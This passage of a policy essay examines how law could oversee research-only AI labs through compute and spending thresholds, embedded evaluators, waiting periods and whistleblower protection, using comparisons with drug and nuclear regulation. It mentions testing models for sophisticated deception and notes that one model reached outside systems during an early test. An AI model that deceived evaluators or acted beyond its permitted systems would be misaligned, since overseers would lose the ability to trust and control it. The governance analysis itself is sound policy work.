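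A law could also impose duties on a developer when tests of its models show, for example, signs of sophisticated deception or an ability to help with biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since a lab could avoid the duties by not running the tests. The law could prevent this by requiring the tests above a low level of computing power. But Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that researchers know which abilities would justify concern or how to measure them, especially while a model is still in training.

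A single assessment would soon be out of date, whichever trigger a law used. Kwon and Casper propose that companies keep records of model changes, which an auditor could inspect, and that regulators visit periodically. An 80-person lab with one large model should be able to manage the record-keeping, but officials would need enough expertise to understand what they found.

### Amodei's plan for evaluators and waiting periods

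On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive published the outline of a federal law that would directly regulate research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a general pause but wants companies to slow down. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the main elements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
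- Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with roughly the same access as employees.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
- The law would also moderate how quickly AI capabilities advanced across the industry.

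No part of the plan depends on the developer having customers. If Congress defined frontier companies by the thresholds in Anthropic's June framework, all of it would apply to the example lab.

The power to block training and internal use is the largest departure from existing law. Neither SB 53 nor Hawley and Blumenthal's bill includes it. During the summer, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate. Amodei's plan comes close to requiring this, because a lab would have to satisfy someone other than its own managers.

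Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen. For the example lab, 90 days is about 9 per cent of the time it can operate on its present funding. Its researchers could keep working, but without using their best model. Whether the wait applied would depend on what "significantly greater capabilities" meant. A new lab's first large model might be far better than anything it had before and still be well behind Anthropic's. The wait would apply if officials compared the model with the lab's own earlier ones, but might not if they compared it with the best in the industry.

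In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports most of the plan but considers it too weak. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of this length would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The estimate is very uncertain and rests on the generous assumption that the wait would apply to every small improvement from January 2027. Lifland would prefer a pause and an international agreement, and favours limits on the computing power companies use for AI research. These limits would also apply to a lab that never released a model, but they would affect a small lab only if legislators set them low enough.

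Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait after training each model. It has also postponed its next training run from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. A neolab could copy the 14-day wait without a change in the law.

According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants a federal law that sets a minimum standard and lets states go further in most areas. Such a law would preserve the example lab's few duties under SB 53, whereas the House draft would bar state laws on AI development.

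The plan is not yet a bill. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they passed. The states' record is also discouraging for ambitious proposals. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

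### Which triggers catch a cheaper lab

The example lab is large enough to meet several of these tests. A second, smaller hypothetical lab spends $100 million a year on research, has no revenue, and uses its model only to help design the next one. At the usual prices, its entire annual budget would buy about 7×10^25 operations.

| Trigger | The example lab | The $100 million lab |
|---|---|---|
| Release to outsiders | No | No |
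| Revenue over $500 million | No | No |
| Training compute over 10^26 operations | Yes | No; one run would cost about $140 million |
| Training compute over 10^25 operations | Yes | Yes, if it spends about $14 million on one run |
| Research spending over $1 billion | Yes, by $100 million | No |
| Dangerous capability | Only if someone tests for it and finds it | Only if someone tests for it and finds it |
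| Model helps to build its successor | Yes, if staff use it for this | Yes |

A research spending threshold would identify labs like the example lab much better than a revenue threshold, but it would miss the cheaper lab, which spends only a tenth of the required amount. Anthropic's June framework would also miss the cheaper lab because it requires high spending or revenue in addition to 10^25 operations. A threshold of 10^25 operations alone would cover that lab, along with many others that are probably harmless.

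Legislators could set different thresholds for different duties. They could require a lab to register and run basic tests at 10^25 operations, and reserve evaluators and waiting periods for labs that spent $1 billion or whose models did badly in the tests. The lab that spent less would then have some paperwork, and officials would know it existed.

### Drug trials and nuclear inspection

American drug companies, many of which have no revenue, come under supervision long before they sell anything. Before a company first tests a new drug on people, it must send the Food and Drug Administration its laboratory results and a detailed plan, and the agency has 30 days to object. The agency can also halt a trial after it starts, and the company must report serious unexpected side effects while the trial continues. These duties begin when a company is about to put someone at risk, a principle that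 does not currently apply to research-only labs.

The comparison with drug trials has limits. A drug stays the same during a trial, while a lab can change its model every week. Drug companies also don't need this permission for early work on cells and animals, because a failed compound in a laboratory is unlikely to hurt the public. But an AI model can reach outside systems even in an early test, as Anthropic's did. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a comparison with banks, which regulators supervise as whole companies. A failure elsewhere in a bank can make its product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug company can't normally make a pill more dangerous after shipping it.

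Nuclear regulation is a better precedent for an AI system that is never released. An American university needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a research reactor, even if it sells no electricity, because the danger comes from operating the reactor. Kwon and Casper note that inspectors at nuclear power plants work on site and have access to monitoring data in real time. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have a similar position. Ball and Ramakrishnan treat the full nuclear system, with a licence for each site and security clearances for staff, as the strictest model available, but don't say whether AI needs it.

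An AI lab would be harder to supervise than a nuclear reactor. Nuclear fuel is easier to track than a model's weights because it is scarce and radioactive, whereas an employee could copy the weights onto a few disks. Engineers also know which temperatures and pressures are safe in a reactor, but an evaluator at the example lab could read every record of the model's behaviour and still have no agreed limit to compare it with.

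### Objections to regulating research

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Sacks's argument that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Sacks also thinks the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

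Fixed costs are a heavier burden for small companies. The $2.5 million a year assumed earlier for SB 53's full duties is a trivial share of the example lab's research budget but 2.5 per cent of the cheaper lab's. Waiting periods would cost more. But this is a reason to set thresholds, and a threshold of $1 billion in research spending would exempt almost every company that uses small custom models. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. That is a fair point about risk, but covering those models would make Sacks's objection about cost much stronger.

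Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic's motives is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's thresholds would spare most neolabs today but would apply to one just as it became large enough to compete. The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, takes Amodei's concern about a race to the bottom seriously but argues that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. The best answer is for public officials to set the thresholds and license the evaluators. An article in Lawfare instead defends a self-regulatory body to which all frontier developers would belong and whose rules would have the force of law. A government agency would supervise the body, and members could appeal to that agency and then to a federal court. The rules would bind research-only labs even if they had no revenue, but those labs would have good reason to be concerned about how many votes Anthropic,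 Google and OpenAI got.

Regulation could also discourage useful research. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that a badly drawn boundary could burden harmless experiments, including safety research that deliberately creates a faulty model. Registration and reporting would hinder such work only slightly, but a power to block training could hinder it a great deal, particularly if officials used it as abruptly as the Commerce Department did against Anthropic in June. Amodei therefore wants a well-defined administrative process, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports the blocking power but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of measuring risk is immature.

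Secrecy is a more serious concern for a research-only lab than for a company with products, because unpublished ideas may be almost all the lab has. An evaluator with an employee's access to an 80-person lab would soon know most of those ideas, and could later join a competitor. Kwon and Casper reply that regulators in other high-risk industries inspect confidential work under rules that prevent disclosure. A law could also bar evaluators from working for a competitor for a year or two.

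Detection remains the weakest part of all these proposals. A lab could train a model with 10^25 operations on 5,000 rented chips in about two months, and in a data-centre report the lab might look like any other large customer. Penalties also need to work on a company that earns nothing. Karpf points out that bank regulators have influence because they can impose serious penalties, while outside evaluators at an AI lab can't. Of the penalties Kwon and Casper list, fines based on revenue and bans on release would have little effect on the example lab. Personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent an internal model would be a real deterrent.

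Someone would still have to discover the misrepresentation. Kwon and Casper conclude that staff may be the only reliable source of information about violations, so the other remedies depend on whistleblower protection. At the example lab, that protection would need to cover all 80 employees, including the 77 who don't work on safety.
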